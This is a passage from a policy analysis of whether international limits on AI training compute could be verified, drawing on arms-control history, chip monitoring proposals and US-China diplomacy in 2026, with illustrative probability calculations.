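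CSIS also notes that the draft it examined did not say what would happen if users faked their signals or broke into the protected part of the chip. If smugglers can do that easily, the checks will burden honest customers without stopping dishonest ones. Avellar argues that a check can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is convincing for export controls, because stopping half of the smuggled chips is better than stopping none. It is less convincing for a treaty with a low compute threshold, since a few hundred undetected chips could be enough for a violation.

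The Chip Security Act is a poor guide to how hard companies would fight a rule that stopped them from using their chips. Switching off a site the size of Colossus 2 for a year would cost about $19 billion in lost rent, assuming $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A software scheme that checks where chips are would cost less than $1 million. Nvidia accepted monitoring of some foreign customers after a few weeks of severe political pressure, but getting the owner of a site as large as Colossus 2 to accept a shutdown would take either a law it could not escape or a great deal of compensation.

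## Why states refuse access even when the checks would work

No higher authority can force a major power to accept inspections the way a government can force a company. Major powers usually refuse access for one or more of three reasons: they fear that inspectors could learn military and economic secrets unrelated to the agreement, they fear that hardware controlled by another country could stop working in a crisis, or they reject any outside limit on what they regard as a source of national power.

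These objections need different answers. Better engineering can reduce what inspectors learn, but it helps with dependence only if the parties also agree on who holds the keys. It does nothing to persuade a government that objects to the limit itself. Such a government may still prefer to cite the risk of spying, because that sounds more reasonable than opposing the limit.

### What it costs to prove compliance

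Rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If satellites and spies can reveal enough, the parties don't need inspectors. If not, an agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

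An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 7 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is m, it can expect to gain

3(1 − m) − 7m = 3 − 10m

The expected gain from cheating falls to zero when m, the chance of catching a violation, is 0.3, so inspectors need at least a 30% chance of detection. Suppose that m also equals the level of monitoring, that the host loses 10 × m in exposed secrets, and that the agreement is worth 2 to the host. The host will accept monitoring only up to 0.2, which is too little to deter cheating. If engineers halve the leakage, the host loses 5 × m and will accept monitoring up to 0.4. Any level between 0.3 and 0.4 then satisfies both sides.

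In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring exposed no secrets, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would gain no more than it could in an open arms race, because its rival would notice immediately and respond just as fast. This is more hopeful than the earlier calculation, in which a large enough lead makes cheating worthwhile even if it is certain to be discovered. But Coe and Vaynman assume that a rival can react while the cheating is still small. That is a fair assumption for battleships, which take years to build, but a poor one for a training run that takes three days, or for a rival that has switched off its own chips under the agreement.

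States can refuse inspections to hide weaknesses as well as strengths. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. The head of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain did agree to limit its battleships, which foreign spies could count without being given access. A Chinese government with fewer working chips than its rivals believed, or an American one with data centres idle for lack of electricity, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

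### Three inspections or seven

During negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted inspections at one point but could not agree on how many. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States had suggested 20 visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, claiming that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

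Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962. But Moscow would allow two or three at most, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, and neither side went further.

To see what difference the four extra visits might have made, suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors had 100 suspicious tremors to choose from in a year and that ten were secret tests. Seven random visits would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one test, and three visits about a 27% chance. If the required chance were 30%, as in the example above, seven visits would be enough and three would fall just short. But no seismologist could have said what chance of detection was enough. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada,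 writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, describes both seven and three visits as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always find more uncertainty about verification. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the negotiations, describes the dispute over "cavity decoupling", in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed that all of these factors would favour the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the risk of being caught. Daley expects the same of compute, where opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

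The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory. They took only 12 days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for more than 25 years. A compute agreement could similarly cover only facilities large enough to see from outside, leaving out small clusters. That would suit a limit of 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

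States could also disagree again over how many inspections to allow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If satellite images wrongly flagged 1,000 buildings, as in the earlier example, 20 random visits would have about a 2% chance of reaching the one building with a hidden cluster.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the American campaign to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate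 with people plotting a coup.

Saddam's safety depended on the same sites that inspectors most needed to see. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would reveal how he protected himself there. The agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or the agency's sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

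Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest governments rarely refuse. Suppose 90% of cheats and 60% of honest governments would turn inspectors away from such sites. A refusal should then raise a 30% suspicion of cheating only to about 39%. If just 10% of honest governments would refuse, it should raise the suspicion to about 79%. Baker and colleagues note that treating refusal as a sign of guilt is common in nuclear non-proliferation. This is sensible only if an innocent country could safely grant access.

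Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime, but this is harder to accept. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so suspicion of Iraq had some basis. The United States had also made it official policy in 1998 to support Saddam's removal, and a leader has little reason to comply if he expects his rival to seek his overthrow anyway.

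The case shows that an international inspectorate may not solve the problem of spying. Coe and Vaynman list neutral monitors as a possible remedy, but only if both sides trust them to report cheating and keep out spies. A compute inspectorate would probably include American and Chinese engineers, since few other countries have the expertise, and each government would suspect that the other's engineers also worked for an intelligence agency.

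### How AI compares with other technologies

Some technologies are much easier than others to inspect without exposing unrelated secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the differences by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is highly integrated.

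They examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

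Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are a good example, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit such weapons. The American government can find inspection as threatening as the government of a closed society does. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could help, but that what they revealed could create "an unacceptable risk".

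Fears about economic secrets have been easier to overcome. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they accepted inspections anyway. West Germany's nuclear industry was fairly separate from its armed forces, and its officials saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that the country was not building a bomb.

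Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and conclude that attempts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Their evidence doesn't establish this for compute limits, because their 24 cases leave out components such as microprocessors, and therefore AI chips. They are also discussing limits on military AI, where an inspector would have to read the software to find out what it was for. A compute limit avoids this problem because it covers every large training run, whatever its purpose.

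Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A compute limit would also restrict civilian activity to make checking easier, and how much it restricted would depend on the threshold. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would affect a handful of companies, while 10^24 would affect many more.

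The other half of Vaynman and Volpe's argument still applies to compute. A single data centre may serve a bank, a university, an intelligence agency and the army. Even inspectors who only measured how much computing took place would be working among systems that hold all these customers' secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict how they use AI instead of what they build. The understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans involved in military decisions is one such rule. According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement after their talks included it. Rules on use don't require inspections, but other countries usually learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

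### Why better analysis can make access harder to get

One answer to the trade-off is to give inspectors very little data and use software to learn more from it, but Daley warns in War on the Rocks that the same software also extracts more secrets. Even if a data centre reported only its total computing each week, a long series of reports might show when a developer starts and finishes its experiments and how often its chips break down. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, power readings, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. They could also store the reports and study them with better AI in five years, so the host has to consider what its data might reveal later.

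Whether better analysis helps an agreement depends on which grows faster, detection or leakage. The example from earlier can be extended to show this.

| Case | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Most monitoring the host accepts | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| Leakage halved | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Better analysis doubles detection only | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |
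| Better analysis doubles detection and leakage | 0.15 | 0.10 | No |

If analysis doubles detection, the two sides can agree as long as leakage rises by no more than a third. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real data centre, so Daley's argument shows only that better analysis could make agreement harder.

He describes a cycle that could follow, in which a state that fears spying restricts what it reports. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the state's fear of spying.

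Daley proposes to slow this down with a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore irrelevant data. The body running the system would have to specify in advance what each method could reveal, test whether repeated queries or combinations of data revealed more, and limit how long anyone stored the results. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown this to work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

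Filterability would be a clear improvement on the inspections in Iraq, because a government could prove that inspectors had collected something they shouldn't have. But it would not control what intelligence agencies work out by combining permitted data with their own. China would probably lose more secrecy than the United States, because Epoch AI's public catalogue already covers many American data centres and official reports on them would add less to what rivals know. This fits Coe and Vaynman's finding that American officials often wanted inspections more than their Soviet counterparts did, because the Americans believed their country's openness already gave the Soviet Union an advantage.

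### Hardware that another country controls

A state may fear monitored chips even if no inspector sees its data. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration had recently agreed to let Nvidia resume selling it there. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

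Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they had no "kill switches" and should not have them. The regulator published no evidence to the contrary.

Beijing may have had other motives for the summons. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and suspicion of Nvidia supports that policy whether or not anyone has found a backdoor. China also kept buying Nvidia's less advanced chips, which suggests that the government will tolerate some dependence on foreign hardware when its companies need it.

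The fear is still reasonable. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, and the United States has treated Chinese equipment in much the same way. In November 2022, the Federal Communications Commission barred new Huawei and ZTE equipment from the American market as a threat to national security, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to use chips that Beijing could switch off.

This affects the order in which governments introduce monitoring. American export controls could give officials practice with a chip register, but they lead Chinese officials to see location checks as an American weapon. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies is an example, because it supports audits by the US Commerce Department. A treaty could use the same timed replies, but they would have to go to a joint body, and Chinese engineers would have to be able to examine the software. It will be harder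 to convince Beijing that a treaty version is different the longer Washington alone receives the data.

### Objections to the limit itself

Some governments would refuse access even if inspectors learned no secrets and nobody abroad could switch off a chip. In 1963 a secret American study concluded that Soviet leaders feared inspections mainly for military reasons, but also had a "fundamental objection" to any authority they did not control operating on Soviet territory.

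American officials have recently raised a similar objection. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, and he did so again in 2026. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He added that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

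These statements are strong evidence that the United States will not join a powerful new international agency in the near future. They are weaker evidence against an agreement between Washington and Beijing without such an agency, because much of the language is aimed at global bodies. But "anything to control or stifle" would cover any compute limit, however few countries signed it.

In a more substantial version of the objection, the National Institute for Public Policy argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over compute, chip plants, talent and energy. The point about counting is weak for compute, because chips can be counted. The rest is more convincing, because a government that regards compute as the basis of its industrial strength will see a cap as a limit on its whole economy and will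 want much more in return than it would for giving up a type of missile.

China's public position sounds more favourable. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports international governance under the United Nations, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The 2023 initiative also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, which could easily include a coalition that denied chips to outsiders. Neither proposal offers foreign inspectors access to China's data centres, so China's support for governance does not imply consent to verification.

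China also has less compute than the United States, and a cap could make that gap permanent. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it has caught up. China could take the same view of compute. An equal limit for both countries would remove this objection but would require the United States to give up much more.

Governments demand less proof at home than a compute treaty would require. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and President Biden's former reporting rules both relied on figures supplied by the developers, with no independent technical check.

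These positions can change. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*). This gives negotiators a reason to have a draft agreement ready, although a later change of leader could also end the agreement.

### Countries with little compute

Most governments have no part in the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. These countries have few data centres for inspectors to visit and few secrets in them to protect. They mainly worry that a compute agreement would keep them permanently dependent on the countries that already have chips.

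The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and promised the others help with peaceful nuclear technology. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own bomb. A compute agreement would be harder to defend in some respects, because the restricted technology is also useful for medicine, education and ordinary business.

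Under a strict limit, the main parties could not ignore small countries. A country with one thousandth of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would have about 20,000, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. A small state that refused inspection could also host a foreign company trying to evade the limit. The main parties would therefore need the state's consent to inspection, or would have to keep it from getting enough chips for such a run.

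The draft by Scher and colleagues would let such countries rent compute in monitored data centres abroad without the cost of building their own. The host could cut them off during a dispute, however, so they would still be dependent. They could reasonably ask for a guaranteed share of computing time and a vote on when anyone may withdraw it. Under the draft's two-member Executive Council, most countries would be accepting rules that the United States and China could change.

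### Exempting military sites

The simplest way to protect military secrets is to exclude military sites from inspection, and governments have often done so. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military uses, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend this choice, arguing that access to the bases could have helped the United States select targets for an attack, and that Iran might not have accepted a deal with perfect transparency.

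Nuclear agreements can exempt some sites from inspection because producing the material for a bomb requires large, slow facilities, which inspectors can watch elsewhere. An exempt data centre, however, can carry out an entire prohibited training run by itself. Nuclear work also tends to leave traces of uranium that inspectors can find years later, while a finished training run may leave only files, which someone can copy and delete.

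How much an exemption weakens a compute agreement depends on how many chips it covers. Under the same assumptions as before, 80,000 exempt H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. With 8,000, the run would take about ten years, which the other parties might accept. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, 8,000 exempt chips could reach it in less than four days. Even an exemption for 80 would be too large, because they could reach it in about a year.

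The parties could therefore cap the number of exempt chips and count those entering and leaving each military site, without looking at what happens inside. They would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, and stop governments from declaring ordinary commercial sites military. The United States would be strongly tempted to do so, because its armed forces buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

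### What managed access and shared control can offer

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty, they found a way to limit what inspectors saw. In the early 1980s the American side proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and industrial processes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides solved this by giving inspectors close access to only one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted the risk that some violations could go undetected.

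Managed access suits chip counting, since inspectors could stand at the gate of a data centre and record what went in. It is harder to use for checking what the chips are doing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that grants managed access may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors need to check. They would need the privacy-preserving methods described earlier, most of which are not ready.

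Managed access mainly addresses the objection about secrets. Addressing the fear of dependence requires shared control, in which no single country can disable the hardware. One possibility is a chip that needs regular licence renewals from several authorities, for example one American, one Chinese and one from a third country. The number of renewals required would determine whether one country could disable the chip by withholding its renewal, or would need others to withhold theirs too.

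| Renewals a chip needs | Who could stop a violation by the United States or China | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Nobody, because the violator renews its own licences | The licences restrain nobody |
| Two of three | The other two authorities together | The third country decides every dispute |
| Three of three | Either of the others alone | One country can shut down its rival's chips |

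Requiring two renewals looks best, but only if Washington and Beijing each trust the third country to resist pressure from the other. Adding authorities would spread the third country's power, but the two governments would then argue about which countries to include. Each government would also have to verify that the chips obeyed the licences and had no secret second switch.

Agreeing on who gives something up first could be as hard as agreeing on the design of the controls. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own nuclear work first, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Shared control of chips could fail for the same reason if China had to install the new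 hardware while the United States kept its older, unrestricted chips.

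## One agreement taken through all four tests

Daley's example in War on the Rocks is the modest bargain mentioned earlier. The United States and China would declare training runs above a set size in advance and let each other monitor them. Each country would pass laws requiring its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if the records and inventories did not match. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

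Daley does not name a threshold, but 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable one to test. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run that large costs about $1.4 billion, so very few companies would ever have to declare one.

### Declaring runs above 10^27 FLOP

| Test | What the agreement needs | Who can refuse | Present evidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would anyone find an undeclared run? | A nearly complete account of what the largest sites do, and a search for hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips | Nobody, for satellites; the host state, for everything else | Sites that large are hard to hide; nobody has tried the accounting on a hostile operator | A long trial against a team trying to cheat; much more efficient algorithms |
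| Could anyone compel compliance? | A new statute in each country | Congress, the President and American courts; China's leadership | The chemical inspection law is a workable model; Biden's reporting order lasted 15 months | A reporting law for large runs that survives a change of president |
| Would companies cooperate? | Advance notice of runs, honest records, devices on site | Developers, cloud providers and, for on-chip checks, chip makers | Nvidia accepted monitoring of some customers under pressure; developers have faced nothing similar | A pilot that measures cost and leaked secrets |
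| Would states admit the checks, and stay in? | Access for a secretariat that the rival helps to run | Either government, at any time | A dialogue and a planned alert channel, with no access to anything | One reciprocal visit, or one run declared to the other side |

The agreement would probably pass the technical test if both countries cooperated. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days, using 7% of its yearly chip-hours, so the secretariat would have to account for the other 93%. That is demanding, but much easier than accounting for the 99% or more that a low threshold requires. A violator with a hidden site would need about 80,000 H100s to finish within a year. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia is about that size, and Epoch AI could estimate its capacity from outside the country.

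The secretariat would also have to notice an undeclared run before it finished. With monthly reports from Colossus 2, the run could be over before the report arrived. With weekly reports, the discrepancy would appear when the run was no more than about a quarter finished. At the Huawei site, where the same run would take a year, monthly reports would be frequent enough.

Daley treats hiding a cluster as a problem of detection, and dividing a run among several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Suppose a developer stops at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a sister company continues from the saved weights, so that each stays below the threshold. The law would have to count both stages as one run, and the secretariat would have to be able to trace the weights from one company to the other.

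A violator would at least gain less from cheating than it would under a ban. It could lawfully carry out the same run by declaring it, so hiding the run would gain it only surprise.

The legal test is harder, but Congress has considered some of the necessary duties for domestic reasons. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of leading models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty covers the size of a training run, though Congress could add that. Sending the information on to a body that Beijing helped to run would need separate authority, which would surely be much harder to get through Congress.

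Companies would lose little money under such an agreement, because they could still train what they liked. Their main objection would be that rivals could learn from a declaration when to expect the next model. Fist and colleagues argue that the leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They make an exception for new breakthroughs and oppose making even general disclosures compulsory. The date and size of one company's next run are more sensitive than a general trend. The secretariat could protect them by withholding the declaration until the run was over, but that would remove the advance warning.

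The secretariat's access is therefore the weakest part of this agreement, and the events of autumn 2026 offer some evidence about it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line beforehand, but the meeting ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House then published a fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would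 justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the alert mechanism was not yet working and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

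The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, though the Chinese summary of the talks said both had pledged more cooperation on AI. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

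None of the published commitments limits compute or lets either side verify anything about the other's chips or training runs. An alert channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, so a government that wanted to conceal a run could leave it out.

Trump's words are stronger evidence than the lack of detail. In September he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Daley's agreement would not require slowing down, but it would require some opening up. After Shenzhen, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Daley acknowledges that a leader who believes this would have no reason to join.

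A president's position, however, can evidently change much faster than a statute or a chip design. Within eight weeks, Trump went from refusing to put brakes on AI to announcing guardrails. The United States was having more and more technology outages at the time, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, but KJZZ does not report that the outages changed his mind about China.

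### The San Francisco Declaration

To keep the example simple, Daley treats the agreement as a bargain between two countries. In practice it would also need to include the countries that host relevant chips and cloud services, because an American or Chinese company could carry out an undeclared run in one of them. The United States has begun to organise some of these countries for a different purpose.

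On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), says the declaration sets out which technologies and infrastructure the signatories should protect. It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience. According to VOA, the signatories also said they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

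The announcement mentions no limit on compute and no check on what a signatory does with its own chips. Each country would enforce its "respective policies" against outsiders, which is nearly the opposite of letting a rival verify its conduct. The declaration is also non-binding, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out.

It could still help a later agreement, because countries that share information about smuggled chips are collecting some of the data a chip register needs. But the ten signatories do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, on which the supply of advanced chips depends. China's foreign ministry responded by opposing closed and exclusive blocs, and since July China has had its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. The Standard also reports that Singapore and Australia kept their AI contacts with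 Beijing open within days of signing, and that Kazakhstan belongs to both camps. Such countries might be willing to host a joint secretariat, if only because they want good relations with both sides.

Trump also said after Shenzhen that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, fewer third countries would matter to the agreement, but more of the inspections would have to happen in the United States.

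### A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP

The strictest of the proposed agreements forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It differs from Daley's in both its rule and the size of run it applies to, and the difference in size alone has large consequences.

| | Declaring runs above 10^27 FLOP | Banning runs above 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a run at the threshold | $1.4 billion | $1.4 million |
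| H100s needed to complete it in a year | 80,000 | 80 |
| Time it would take Colossus 2 | 26 days | 38 minutes |
| Share of Colossus 2's yearly chip-hours that could go unexplained | 7% | 0.007% |

Even if both governments agreed to everything, Congress passed the law and every company cooperated, inspectors would have no reliable way to find 80 chips in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find hidden facilities, a regime monitors only the compute that its owners choose to show. Their comparison of proposals also lists a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, which eight H100s, the number in one standard Nvidia server, could reach in a year.

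The other barriers to the ban are higher too. Many more firms and universities can afford a $1.4 million run than a $1.4 billion one, so the ban would cover many more organizations with reason to oppose it. Neither government would sign either agreement today. If both did, the warning agreement could probably work, but nobody could be confident that others were respecting the ban. The technical barrier therefore binds first for the ban, because it would defeat the agreement even if there were no others.

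This conclusion depends on what the ban is for. If the low limit is only a safety margin, inspectors can miss a few runs of 10^24 FLOP without defeating the ban's purpose, and the refusal of companies and states becomes the main obstacle again.

### How solving one problem creates another

Negotiators can often remove one of the four barriers, but the difficulty tends to reappear somewhere else.

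| Change to the agreement | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Send inspectors now | There is no wait for new technology | The host exposes staff, layouts and records |
| Build the checks into chips | Inspectors need fewer visits and see fewer secrets | Chip makers must take part, and both sides must trust the factory |
| Fit devices to existing data centres | Old chips can stay in use, and inspectors see less | The owner must admit devices that nobody has yet tested at scale |
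| Report weekly instead of monthly | Warning arrives before a run ends | Rivals learn more about when developers run experiments |
| Exempt military sites | Armed forces have less to object to | Chips in exempt sites can do undeclared work |
| Start with export rules | No treaty is necessary | Beijing comes to see monitoring as an American weapon |

The choice between inspectors and chips matters most. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. With these simple methods, the article argues, conducting an unapproved run unnoticed would be like getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller spotting it. The comparison works for a site like Colossus 2, but not for a container of 80 chips, which could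 operate unnoticed. The plan would also give a rival's inspectors daily contact with the engineers who know a company's most valuable secrets, which is the access Trump said he did not want to give.

Checks built into chips would reveal much less, but by the earlier estimates they would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. Inspectors would also have to trust the factory rather than the data centre. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan counted its operations accurately, and American inspectors would have to believe the same of a Huawei chip. A country that refused to admit inspectors therefore could not solve its problem on its own by asking for better chips.

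Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres and that would protect the owners' secrets. This is a possible compromise because, if the equipment worked, it would avoid both the wait for new chips and the worst of the intrusion. Negotiators cannot rely on the proposal yet because the paper is a working draft, published partly so that engineers and diplomats will point out its mistakes.

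Because of these trade-offs, an analyst should judge each design as a whole and not by its best feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a violation, and there is a 20% chance that states would admit them. On-chip checks would have a 50% chance of being ready and working, and there is a 60% chance that states would accept them. Multiplying these gives inspections an 18% chance of success and on-chip checks a 30% chance. Neither design has the 54% chance that comes from combining the 90% for inspections with the 60% for on-chip checks.

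### Putting the four judgements together

The chance that an agreement passes all four tests is the product of its chances on each one, provided that each chance assumes the agreement has passed the tests before it. Using invented numbers, suppose the checks in Daley's agreement have a 0.8 chance of working if everyone allows them. If the checks pass that test, there is a 0.6 chance that both countries pass adequate laws. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that companies cooperate, and if companies cooperate, there is a 0.4 chance that the two states admit the checks and stay in the agreement.

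0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096

The agreement has about a 10% chance of success, although only one of the four probabilities is below one half. Perfect technology would raise this to 12%, while doubling the lowest probability, from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise it to 19%.

Where to spend money also depends on how much each improvement would cost. Adding 0.1 to the technical chance raises the total to 10.8%, while adding 0.1 to the states' chance raises it to 12%. But if a few million dollars of engineering could achieve the first improvement and nobody knew how to achieve the second, the engineering would be the better investment.

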